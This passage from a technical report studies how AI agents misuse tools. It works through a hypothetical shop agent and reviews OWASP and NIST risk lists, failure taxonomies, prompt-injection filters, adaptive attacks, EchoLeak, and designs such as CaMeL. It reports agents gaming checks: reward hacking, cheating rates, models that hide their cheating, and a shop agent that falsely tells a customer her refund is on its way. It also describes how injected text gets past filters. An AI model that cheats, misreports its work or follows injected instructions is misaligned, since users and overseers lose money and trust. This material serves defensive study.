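| Excessive scope | **Strong:** excessive agency | **Strong:** tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse | **Missing:** no risk for an agent's permissions |
| Confused deputy | **Partial:** excessive agency, prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure, depending on the case | **Strong:** identity and privilege abuse | **Weak:** information security |
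| Resource exhaustion | **Strong:** unbounded consumption | **Partial:** tool misuse; cascading failures if it spreads | **Partial:** information security, for loss of availability |

OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including AI 600-1 and the agentic list. The mappings save work for a company that has to report under several of these frameworks. But they only link existing entries, so they don't cover accidental mistakes in a tool call's arguments if none of the frameworks has an entry for them.

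### Testing the lists on ordinary mistakes

Wrong tools and wrong arguments, the first two rows, are common and often involve no attacker. Suppose the shop's agent cancels Priya's order when she wanted a refund. If the agent never needed `cancel_order`, the case fits excessive agency, and removing the tool solves it. If customers regularly ask for cancellations, the agent does need the tool, so the permission was reasonable and the agent just chose the wrong tool. This still counts as tool misuse on the agentic list, but that category is so broad that it gives little help in finding a fix.

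The 12p refund is harder to classify. It isn't a good example of excessive agency, because its permissions were correct and the amount was tiny. It also doesn't fit improper output handling, even though the arguments of a tool call are output that other software receives, because the number 12 is safe to process. Respan explains that OWASP reserves this entry for the unsafe use of output, such as text that a web browser would run as code, and places output that is simply wrong under misinformation.

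The remaining category is misinformation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's definition covers incorrect output credible enough to influence an agent's action, as well as text that a person reads. Invicti gives the hypothetical case of a coding assistant that files an urgent ticket about a nonexistent security flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. The assistant used the right tool in the right format, and only the ticket's content was false.

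The ticket fits misinformation well because it contains a false claim that someone believes. The 12p refund may involve no false claim. The model may have had the correct price of £12 for the mug and written 12 because the tool's description didn't mention pence. Calling that misinformation stretches the word and could lead the developer to improve the model's sources of fact when the fault was in the schema.

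Severe mistakes are easier to classify under OWASP's lists. When Antigravity ran `rmdir` on the top level of Tassos's drive, the failure counted as improper output handling, because the software passed a dangerous command to a shell without adequate checks, and as excessive agency, because the agent had permission to delete far more than a cache. Yet the error in the call was the same kind as in the 12p refund, a wrong value for one argument. OWASP's lists describe the size of the damage and the conditions that allowed it better than they describe the mistake itself.

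NIST's profile gives a similar result. If the agent sends Priya 12p and then tells her that £12 is on its way, the message counts as confabulation but the incorrect refund doesn't. A call to a nonexistent tool, such as `refund_item`, fits none of the lists well because it usually does little harm.

Ordinary errors in choosing tools and filling in arguments therefore don't fit clearly into either organisation's categories. Leaving them out is reasonable for a security list, which must omit most software bugs to be short enough to read. It becomes a problem only if a developer treats the list as complete and concludes that an agent with no OWASP findings makes correct tool calls.

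### Controls that fit better than the categories

OWASP's recommendations cover some failures that its headings don't. According to Respan, the 2026 entry on excessive agency advises sending sensitive calls through a policy engine that rechecks the intent and arguments just before a call runs. A rule comparing each refund with the price of the returned item would catch the 12p refund, even though that refund isn't an example of excessive agency. The 2025 edition had already told developers to put authorization in the systems that carry out an action instead of leaving the decision to the model.

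The misinformation entry has another useful control. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by a security testing company, describes a pattern called "claim-check-act", which keeps the model's output separate from the action and verifies it in between. In the shop, the steps could be:

1. The model proposes a refund of 12 for the mug on order 5512.
2. The shop's code turns this into a claim that 12 pence is the right refund for the mug.
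3. The code looks up the mug, finds a price of 1200 pence and stops the refund.

This works well for facts in a trusted record, but it can't establish whether Priya wanted a refund or a replacement, because no database records her preference.

OWASP is also extending its guidance to controls that operate while an agent runs. In September 2026, it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation for this purpose (OWASP, 2026). A standard way to enforce rules would save developers some work, though they would still have to decide what the rules should be.

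OWASP's project leaders advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to build a system around it in which nothing important breaks when the model fails. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, agrees in principle but told ReversingLabs that security teams will respond by adding more gates and approval steps. An agent produces new behaviour on every run, so nobody can approve it all in advance. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt, and argues that limiting an agent's agency also limits its ability to repair its own faults.

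This argument is strongest for frequent errors that do little harm. Fast feedback would reveal the missing word "pence" after one or two bad refunds, and the shop could correct the description for every later customer. The argument is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo, such as leaking a customer list. The gates that Maccherone dislikes also don't have to anticipate everything an agent might do, because a £12 ceiling on Priya's refund blocks any larger amount, however the agent arrived at it.

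### Ranking risks and diagnosing a call

OWASP lists causes, weaknesses and consequences side by side, which is useful when an organisation is deciding where to spend its effort before anything has gone wrong. Prompt injection is a cause, excessive agency is a weakness in how a developer set up the system, and sensitive information disclosure is a consequence. If a hidden instruction in a gift message leads the shop's agent to email the customer list to an outsider, the case fits all three.

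The same overlap makes the list awkward for counting and repairing individual failures. The gift-message case fits three headings, so anyone sorting it must either pick one and lose information or count the case three times. The failure classes overlap too, but each describes what was wrong with a call, so a developer can look for the fault in the log by checking details such as the tool's name, an argument or the person who made the request.

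A general ranking can also differ from the right priorities for one business. Suppose a shop's log for a month contains 90 refunds of 12p that should have been £12, and no sign of prompt injection. Customers are short by £1,069, and correcting the tool's description takes a few minutes, so the shop should do that first, even though OWASP ranks prompt injection at the top. It should still keep its defences against injection, because a single stolen customer list could easily cost more than all 90 errors.

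The shop can keep both kinds of label on the same record. For the search that exposed Tom's orders, a developer who reads "confused deputy" knows to check the customer's identity in `search_orders`. An auditor can use "LLM02:2026" and "ASI03" to compare the case with similar ones at other companies. For the 12p refund, the shop can write "wrong arguments" and leave the OWASP field empty, which is more accurate than choosing the nearest heading.

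## Sorting a failure into a class, and failures that fit none

One incident can fall into several classes, so a developer has to work out which mistake came first, what let it do damage and what made the damage grow.

### A £12 refund that cost £72

Priya asks for her £12 back on the mug. In this version of the shop, code takes her customer number from her login when the agent searches for orders, but the model still supplies the order number for a refund. The refund key covers every payment the shop has taken. Tom paid £75 for order 5521. Here is the log:

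| Line | Step | Result | Total refunded to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_orders` | Order 5512: mug 1200, teapot 4800, nothing refunded | £0 |
| 2 | `issue_refund`: "5521", 1200 | Success | £12 |
| 3 | `search_orders` | Order 5512: nothing refunded | £12 |
| 4 | `issue_refund`: "5521", 1200 | Success | £24 |
| 5–12 | The same two calls, four more times | Success each time | £72 |
| 13 | `search_orders` | Order 5512: nothing refunded | £72 |
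| 14 | `issue_refund`: "5521", 1200 | Error: only £3 left to refund | £72 |
| 15 | Reply to Priya: "Your £12 refund is on its way" | | £72 |

The runtime attaches a new idempotency key to each refund, so the payment service treats every attempt as a separate request.

Line 1 passes all five questions. On line 2 the tool and the amount are right, but the model transposed two digits of the order number. The call also fails the questions about scope and authority, because the key let the agent refund a payment that isn't Priya's. It passes the fifth question, because one refund is a reasonable amount of activity.

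Line 3 is fine, since checking whether a refund has arrived makes sense. Line 4 repeats the failures of line 2 and adds resource exhaustion, because the task needed only one refund. The same goes for every later refund until the payment service's limit stops the one on line 14. Line 15 isn't a tool call, so the five questions don't apply to it, even though it's false and the only line Priya sees.

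To separate the parts, change one thing at a time and work out what the shop would have lost:

| Change | Part it removes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes 5512 | The first error | Nothing. Priya gets her £12 and line 3 confirms it |
| The key works only on Priya's orders | The condition that let the error cause harm | Nothing, though the agent may keep retrying a refused call |
| Every attempt carries the same idempotency key | The event that multiplied the harm | £12 |

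The first error explains the incident but is the hardest of the three to prevent, because a model may always transpose digits again. The broad key was also there during every earlier refund, so an investigation that starts only when money goes missing would have found it late. Model spending would have been a poor alarm because the amount was so small. If the conversation starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 500, the whole episode uses 127,500 input tokens, which cost about 26p at £2 per million.

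### What the log has to record

A log with only the tool, the arguments and the result would show line 2 as an ordinary £12 refund. Sorting the failure takes six more fields:

| Field | Entry for line 2 | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting principal | Priya, from her login | Whose authority the call needed |
| Credential used | Shop refund key, all payments | Whether the permission was too broad |
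| Argument sources | 1200 from line 1; "5521" from nowhere | Whether the values were right |
| Policy decision | Allowed; no rule compared the order with the customer | Which check was missing |
| State before and after | Order 5521: £0, then £12. Order 5512: £0, then £0 | What the call changed, and whether Priya got her money |
| Cost | 5,500 input tokens; £12 paid out | How much the agent consumed |

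The argument source is the quickest way to find the first error, because 5521 appears neither in Priya's message nor in her search results. The policy entry should list the rules that ran, since "allowed" alone could mean that a check passed or that nobody had written one. The credential entry should give the key's name and what it can access, but never the key itself. The log also needs Priya's original request, because nobody can otherwise tell whether a refund was the right tool. It needs a task number too, so that software can add up repeated calls.

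Good logs can still be hard to sort. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face. Its investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, which still lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. They had to hand much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents".

### How researchers label failed runs

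Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the worked solutions of competition mathematics problems into about 12,000 small tools. They then had people read 100 failed runs per model and give each run as many of these nine labels as applied:

| Label | Meaning | Class in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Plan error | The opening plan is illogical or lacks a step | None |
| Tool selection error | The agent calls an irrelevant tool or neglects a suitable one | Wrong tool |
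| Tool hallucination | It calls a tool that isn't on the list | Wrong tool |
| Wrong parameter value | The type is right but the value isn't | Wrong arguments |
| Formatting error | The call breaks the schema | Wrong arguments |
| Thought error | The reasoning contradicts a result, or the agent makes up a call or result | None |
| Observation omission | The agent reasons for several steps without using a tool result it should have used | None |
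| Repeated call | It makes exactly the same call again | Resource exhaustion |
| Incomplete execution | It never gives a final answer | None, unless a loop caused it |

In the shop's log, these labels would cover the wrong order number, the repeated refunds and the false reply, but not the key or Tom's payment, because mathematical tools have no owners or permissions.

The researchers also measured which labels occur together. For each pair, they calculated the share of runs with error *b* that also had error *a*, written *P*(*a* | *b*). Swapping the two errors can change the result. Suppose 20 of 100 failed runs have a wrong value, 60 have a tool selection error and 15 have both. Then 75% of the runs with a wrong value also have a selection error, but 25% of the runs with a selection error also have a wrong value.

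The clearest pattern came from Llama 3-8B, a small open model. When it had only the tools it needed, selection errors occurred with few other kinds of error. They occurred with more kinds when irrelevant tools were added, and with nearly every other kind when the needed tools were missing. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a change in how failures relate to one another, though they stress that they found associations, not causes.

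Removing the right tools can explain at least part of this overlap, because almost any call a model then makes is to an irrelevant tool, and the selection label applies nearly automatically. If 90% of failed runs carry that label, about 90% of the runs with any other error will too, even if the errors are unrelated. A fairer test would compare each percentage with how common the label is overall.

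Albayaydh and colleagues classify these failures differently. They merged more than sixty named categories from their 27 papers into six groups: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety and security, and flaws in the benchmarks. They put invented function names together with wrong numbers of function calls, because both concern identifying the right tool. This grouping is awkward for repair, because a runtime can reject an invented name by looking it up, but a lookup can't detect that the agent should have made three calls instead of two.

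One of the schemes they describe, for testing web services, has four types: choosing the wrong tool, giving it bad input, encountering errors while it runs, and misreading its output. None of ToolScan's seven types covers misreading output. Albayaydh and colleagues accept that another team might draw the boundaries elsewhere, but are somewhat reassured that separate teams have reached similar categories. That reassurance is weaker where one team has borrowed from another. For example, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) based the four classes of customer-service failure in *FAMA* partly on ToolScan.

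Few of these schemes come with a measure of how consistently people apply them. MAST, a list of fourteen ways that groups of agents fail, is an exception, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects the agreement between labellers for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.88 means two people agreed on 94% of cases, if chance alone would make them agree on half. That is high, but it only shows that people can apply the definitions consistently, not that the definitions are useful. Choi and colleagues give no agreement figure for their labels.

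Language models cost less than human labellers, but the evidence on how well they label failures is mixed. In ToolEmu, a 2023 test of agents in simulated high-risk situations, human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that a model had flagged. About three in ten flags were therefore wrong, and the figure does not account for failures the model missed. Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4o and then GPT-4.1-mini to diagnose failed runs, and with both models the two leading causes were misread context and broken company rules. But two models can produce the same totals while labelling individual runs differently, and these two come from the same developer, so they may make the same mistakes.

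### Correct calls with a bad ending

Some failures happen after the tool has returned a correct result. The agent may ignore the result, as in the runs that ToolFailBench labels Result-Ignore, or notice only part of it. In an example from Saeidi and colleagues, an agent tries to send Frank a lunch invitation, and the tool returns the error "sender or receiver does not exist". The agent asks the user only about the receiver. The user confirms that the name is Frank, then supplies a phone number and an email address, but the agent keeps failing because it never questions the sender's name. An error message that named the faulty field would probably have led to the invitation being delivered, while a limit on calls would only have ended the loop sooner.

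An agent may also invent a result, as the shop's agent does when it tells Priya on line 15 that her refund is on its way. Seven search results already in the log showed no refund on her order. This kind of failure can be detected by finding a claim in the reply with no matching result, and the shop can prevent it here by having code write refund confirmations from the payment service's response.

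Stopping early is harder to see, because the log contains only correct steps and then ends. Suppose Priya asks for the refund and for a new delivery address for the teapot, and the agent stops after the refund. This can be hard to distinguish from the skipped calls in the wrong-tool class, where the agent guesses at one step rather than abandoning all the remaining ones. In the telephone and telehealth tasks that Saeidi and colleagues tested, unfinished work was the main cause of failure. A checklist drawn from the user's request would reveal unfinished work that more checks on individual calls would miss.

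### Cheating with the right tools

An agent can also use its tools competently and satisfy a task's checks while violating its intent, which Efroni (2026) calls reward hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Suppose the shop counts a complaint as settled once the customer has had an email. The agent sends Priya a truthful note that it has received her complaint, then closes the case without a refund. The email goes to the right address, exceeds no permission and uses almost no resources. The log could look just like that of an early stop, but here the shop has to change what it counts as a settled complaint.

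Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company launched in December 2026, shows how much models differ. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has run this test on 20 models, and these seven show the spread:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
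| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An average rate of 8% could mean occasional cheating in all 25 scenarios, or cheating every time in two of them and never in the other 23.

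Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than Efroni does. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is overreach, which the question about scope would identify. So the rates don't measure the share of failures that fall outside the five classes.

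Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it. NIST searched old test transcripts with an automated tool and had people confirm each successful cheat, but warns that the tool may have missed some. Efroni considers both human inspection and model judges unreliable, and instead builds shortcuts into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. A shop could do the same when testing its agent.

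Detecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading if other agents can see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected it. An organization whose agents learn from a shared case history should therefore remove rejected shortcuts from it, not just mark them as wrong.

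### When overlapping classes are a problem

Line 2 of the shop's log belongs to three classes. A critic could fairly say that a good classification puts each case in one class, and that classes that overlap this much are poor.

Sorting failures into classes is useful because each class has a different signal and a different repair. A wrong order number can be detected because the value has no source, and a list of permitted orders prevents it. A refund loop can be detected by counting repeated refunds, and a stable idempotency key makes it harmless. A developer forced to choose one label would have a reason to fix only one fault. Saeidi and colleagues offer some evidence that diagnosis helps with repair. They diagnosed each model's main failures, then added only the helper programs suited to them, such as one that restates the company's rules. Across four models, this approach scored about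 5 percentage points higher on airline tasks and 6 higher on retail tasks than an older system that used all its helpers. Part of the gain may come from giving small models less to read. With one of the four models, the older system did better on most of the airline measures.

The objection does hold for counting, as it did for OWASP's list, because line 2 would appear three times in a chart of failures by class. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a collection of user complaints about AI agents, has the same problem. Its *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified reports with about 1.4 labels each. To count incidents, the shop should give each one a main class, taken from the first wrong step in the log, and keep the other classes as tags.

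It also holds when two classes always occur together and need the same repair, since one of them is then redundant. Excessive scope and the confused deputy come close to this on line 2, where a key limited to Priya's orders fixes both. But each can occur without the other. The £60 refund was only excessive scope, because it went beyond Priya's request but involved only her own order. When she asked about Tom's purchases, she got exactly the answer she asked for but had no right to it, so that was a confused deputy failure without excessive scope.

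Vague boundaries are a third case. Two staff members could label the same 50 logs separately and calculate a kappa for each of the five questions. If they can't agree on what counts as excessive scope, a rise in that class may only mean that a different person labelled the logs. They should also be free to answer "none of the five". In the complaints collection, the labelling model marked 43.1% of reports as "other misalignment", almost as many as it put in the largest named category, which suggests that the fourteen categories leave out something common.

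## What a prompt-injection filter catches and what it misses

An injection filter inspects text entering or leaving the model for signs of prompt injection. It is the easiest protection to add to an agent because a developer can install one without changing the model or its tools. It can help only when someone has written hostile text, and there was none in the cases of Priya's 12p refund, the cancelled order and the 400 retries.

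### From text to a decision

Take the gift message that tells the shop's agent to email out the customer list while an employee is waiting for a summary of the day's orders. A typical filter would handle it roughly like this:

1. `search_orders` returns the records, and the runtime passes them to the filter before the model reads them.
2. The filter cuts long text into pieces, because small classifiers can read only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens at a time. Some filters read the beginning and ignore the rest.
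3. A classifier gives each piece a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the piece resembles the injections in its training data. The highest score becomes the score for the whole result.
4. If the score passes a threshold, often 0.5, the runtime drops the result, stops the task or asks a person. Otherwise the text enters the model's context.

The same check can run on what a user types or on documents the software retrieves. Some filters remove only the suspicious part of the text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes one such filter, which would still let the employee get a summary of the orders.

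A second language model can also do the scoring. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave a model the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

Harmless text often contains instructions, such as "click here to subscribe", so a filter has to do more than recognise commands. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. The training penalised wrong classifications, and it also penalised the filter whenever the attacked page's raw score wasn't at least 0.5 above the clean page's. The two pages had the same topic and layout, so the filter couldn't do well just by learning that attacks are common on forums.

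### Detection and false alarms

Liu tested fifteen filters on tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. A third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts instructions into emails, tables and code. To get results known to be harmless, Liu ran the agent benchmarks' correct tool calls without any model or attack.

Because a lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, Liu compared detection rates with each filter's threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text. The first two columns of figures below use the normal threshold instead:

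| Filter | False alarms, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
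| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

In one false alarm, PIGuard gave the tool result "Password updated." a score of 1.00, which would have stopped a harmless banking task.

PIGuard is the best filter in the study on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on, compared with 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that a filter works on text with the same form as its training examples, regardless of the attack's content. A shop should therefore test a filter on its own order records before buying it.

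Large models acting as filters have a similar trade-off. Chen and colleagues' results imply that, on web pages supplied as HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of injections but also flagged 14% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean pages but caught about 80% of injections. The researchers, who mostly work at the AI search company Perplexity, also trained their own small filter, which caught 98% of injections and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. They drew its training and test pages from the same collection, so Liu's findings suggest that it would do worse on other kinds of text.

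### One real alarm in 106

Attacks are probably rare among the documents an ordinary agent reads, and this makes even a small false-alarm rate expensive. If *p* is the share of documents that contain an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents. In a million documents, the filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 106 is real. If the shop's agent reads 10,000 documents a week and each alarm takes five minutes to check, someone will spend more than eight hours a week to find about one attack.

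Improving detection hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Even with 100% detection, it would be one in 101. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise it to one in two. Liu's tests are too small to show whether any filter has a false-alarm rate that low. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but a filter that falsely flags nearly 1% of harmless results could do the same by chance.

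Chen and colleagues' data comes from real browsing. They began with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a classifier had flagged or simple text patterns had matched. Three large models then judged that only 5.3% of these pages contained a real injection. This figure is an imperfect measure of the classifier because it includes the pattern-matched pages.

False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 results and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless tasks lose at least one result.

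### When the attacker can try again

The detection rates above come from fixed lists of attacks. A real attacker can change the wording after a failure.

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no separate filter. The strongest existing attack got the agent to complete the attacker's task 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, developed for that model, did so 81% of the time. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% within 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so the model must have resisted some tasks much better than others.

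Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed much more often than others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

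Chen and colleagues measured directly how much a filter helps against an adaptive attacker. Their automated attacker started from an injection found on a real website, observed what the agent did, and rewrote the text up to 63 times. The agent ran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and an attack counted as successful if the agent achieved the attacker's goal:

| Measure, over 1,024 tasks | No filter | With filter |
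|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original text | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, but an attacker given 64 attempts succeeded only about a tenth less often than without the filter. Nearly all the successful attacks were on pages that the filter had passed. The attacker in the test could study the agent's behaviour after each failure, an advantage that someone who hides text in a gift message may not have.

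### EchoLeak

The best-known case of an attack getting past a filter in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails, files and chats. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), dates from 11 June, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by then.

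An attacker needed only to send one specially written email, and the recipient didn't have to click on it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with other material, follow the email's instructions and send internal data to the attacker.

Microsoft already had a classifier to catch this kind of attack, which it calls a cross-prompt injection attempt. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the email evaded the classifier and then got around further safeguards. The classifier failed against this email, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how many other attacks it stopped, so we can't tell how often it failed in general.

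No customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak, and the public record lists no exploitation of it as of mid-June 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a demonstration because no exploitation is known.

EchoLeak is also a confused-deputy failure, because the sender had no access to the company's files and Copilot did. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' view that an "underprivileged email" shouldn't be able to relate to privileged data. A rule enforcing this would have stopped the attack even though the classifier missed the email.

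### Where there is hostile text to find

Each of the five failure classes can have several causes, as these examples from the shop show:

| Failure class | Mistake by the model or developer | Unclear request | Attacker who injects no instruction | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent cancels an order instead of refunding a mug | "I don't want this any more" leads to a cancellation | An outside server advertises its refund tool as the best one | A web page tells the agent to cancel the order |
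| Wrong arguments | The agent refunds 12p instead of £12 | "Refund the cup" when the order has two cups | A customer gives a false price | An email tells the agent to use a different address |
| Excessive scope | The refund tool has no amount field, so it refunds £60 | "My order came broken" | A customer lies about a broken teapot | A gift message tells the agent to refund every order |
| Confused deputy | The order search doesn't check who is asking | "Has my husband's present arrived?" | A fraudster types in Tom's email address | A gift message asks for the customer list |
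| Resource exhaustion | A refund times out and the agent retries 400 times | "Keep checking until it arrives" | A tool returns endless pages of made-up results | A document tells the agent to repeat a search |
| **Hostile text for a filter to find?** | **No** | **No** | **Rarely** | **Yes** |

A filter might occasionally flag lies or misleading descriptions from attackers who inject no instructions. But a request like "I'd like to see the orders for this address" looks the same whether a legitimate customer or a fraudster types it.

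Ordinary text can also trigger a failure. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports that an agent took unauthorized steps after reading routine content that wasn't meant to manipulate it. Loose permissions and conflicting instructions may have contributed. A filter that flagged content like this would also flag a lot of harmless text.

A simple formula gives the share of all failures that a filter can stop:

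coverage = share of failures caused by injection × detection rate

If we assume for illustration that injection causes 30% of failures, a filter that detects 90% of injections would catch 27% of all failures, and a perfect filter would catch only 30%. The share could be far lower against a persistent attacker. In Chen and colleagues' test, the filter prevented about 10% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 64 attempts. At that rate, it would prevent 3% of all failures.

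### What incident counts can show

Two recent catalogues sort agent incidents by cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, analysed 199 incidents reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The share caused by injection depends enormously on which incidents one counts:

| Incidents counted | Caused by injection | Coverage with 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
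| All 199 | 82 (41%) | 37% |
| 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products | 76 (85%) | 77% |
| 72 incidents with real-world harm | 2 (3%) | 2.5% |

Of the 72 harmful incidents, 62 involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as deleting the wrong database, and having authority that nothing checked. For example, Replit's agent deleted a live database.

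Language models assigned most of the labels. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every label, but another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents and chose the same cause for only 55.

The registry contains 487 records, including some events from before 2025. Of its 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and caused real harm, 34 (42%) had no attacker, compared with 86% in Wang and colleagues' catalogue. Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the gap. For example, the registry includes attack campaigns in which criminals run the agents themselves, while Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by a malicious owner.

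Kumar, HN and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that their counts can't be used to estimate how common any failure is. The other catalogue's counts can't be either. Like OWASP's records, both catalogues omit most small mistakes and unnoticed thefts, while researchers readily publish the injection attacks they find. The share of tool failures caused by injection is therefore unknown, but it seems unlikely to be high if ordinary errors like the 12p refund are also counted.

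Wang and colleagues also rebuilt many of the incidents in simulation and tested five models from 2026 on them. The models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with no attacker. They caused harm in 0% to 28% of sessions where untrusted text contained instructions, and each model's rate was lower than its rate with no attacker. The scenarios aren't a random sample of what agents do, but the results show that models that resist injected text still make harmful mistakes on their own.

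For some of those mistakes, adding notes to tool results works better than filtering the results. The researchers took scenarios that a model usually failed and added a note after each tool result, such as a warning that running the tests would wipe the live database. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm fell to 1 session in 40. With the other four models, it fell to at most 62%, while an irrelevant note of the same length left it at 83% to 98%. Someone has to know about a hazard to write the note, so this helps most with hazards that a developer can list in advance.

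### Designs that work when detection fails

Another approach is to assume that some hostile text will reach the agent and limit what that text can change. CaMeL, a design for agents, does this by separating planning from reading. For the employee's request to summarise the day's orders and send the summary to a colleague, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no orders.
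2. It writes a short program: fetch today's orders, summarise them, and email the summary to the colleague.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. A model with no access to tools writes the summary.
4. The gift message reaches only that second model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the customer list.

The planning model has to write code to handle tool results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that this requires a description of what each tool returns. Two benchmarks lacked these descriptions, and the researchers had to add them before agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. The shop's definition of `issue_refund` also lacks one. A bigger limitation is that some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the employee says "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the plan depends on the untrusted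 text.

Information-flow control attaches labels to data instead. One label records whether a value came from a trusted source, and another records who may receive it. When software combines values, the result takes the strictest labels of its parts, so a summary of 50 orders is untrusted if one of them contains a customer's gift message. Before each tool call, the runtime checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid emailing an address from an untrusted source or sending customer data outside the shop.

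A rule like the second one could have stopped EchoLeak even if nobody had recognised the email as hostile. It could also keep Tom's orders out of Priya's chat, as long as the label on each order named the customer, but it would not prevent the 12p refund.

These labels can spread until the agent can hardly act on anything it has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that reduces this problem by hiding some untrusted content from the planning model. The paper reports a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo compared with agents without such guarantees.

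Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of defence on their rebuilt incidents, then rewrote some of the attacks to get around them. Here are the totals for all five models:

| Kind of defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
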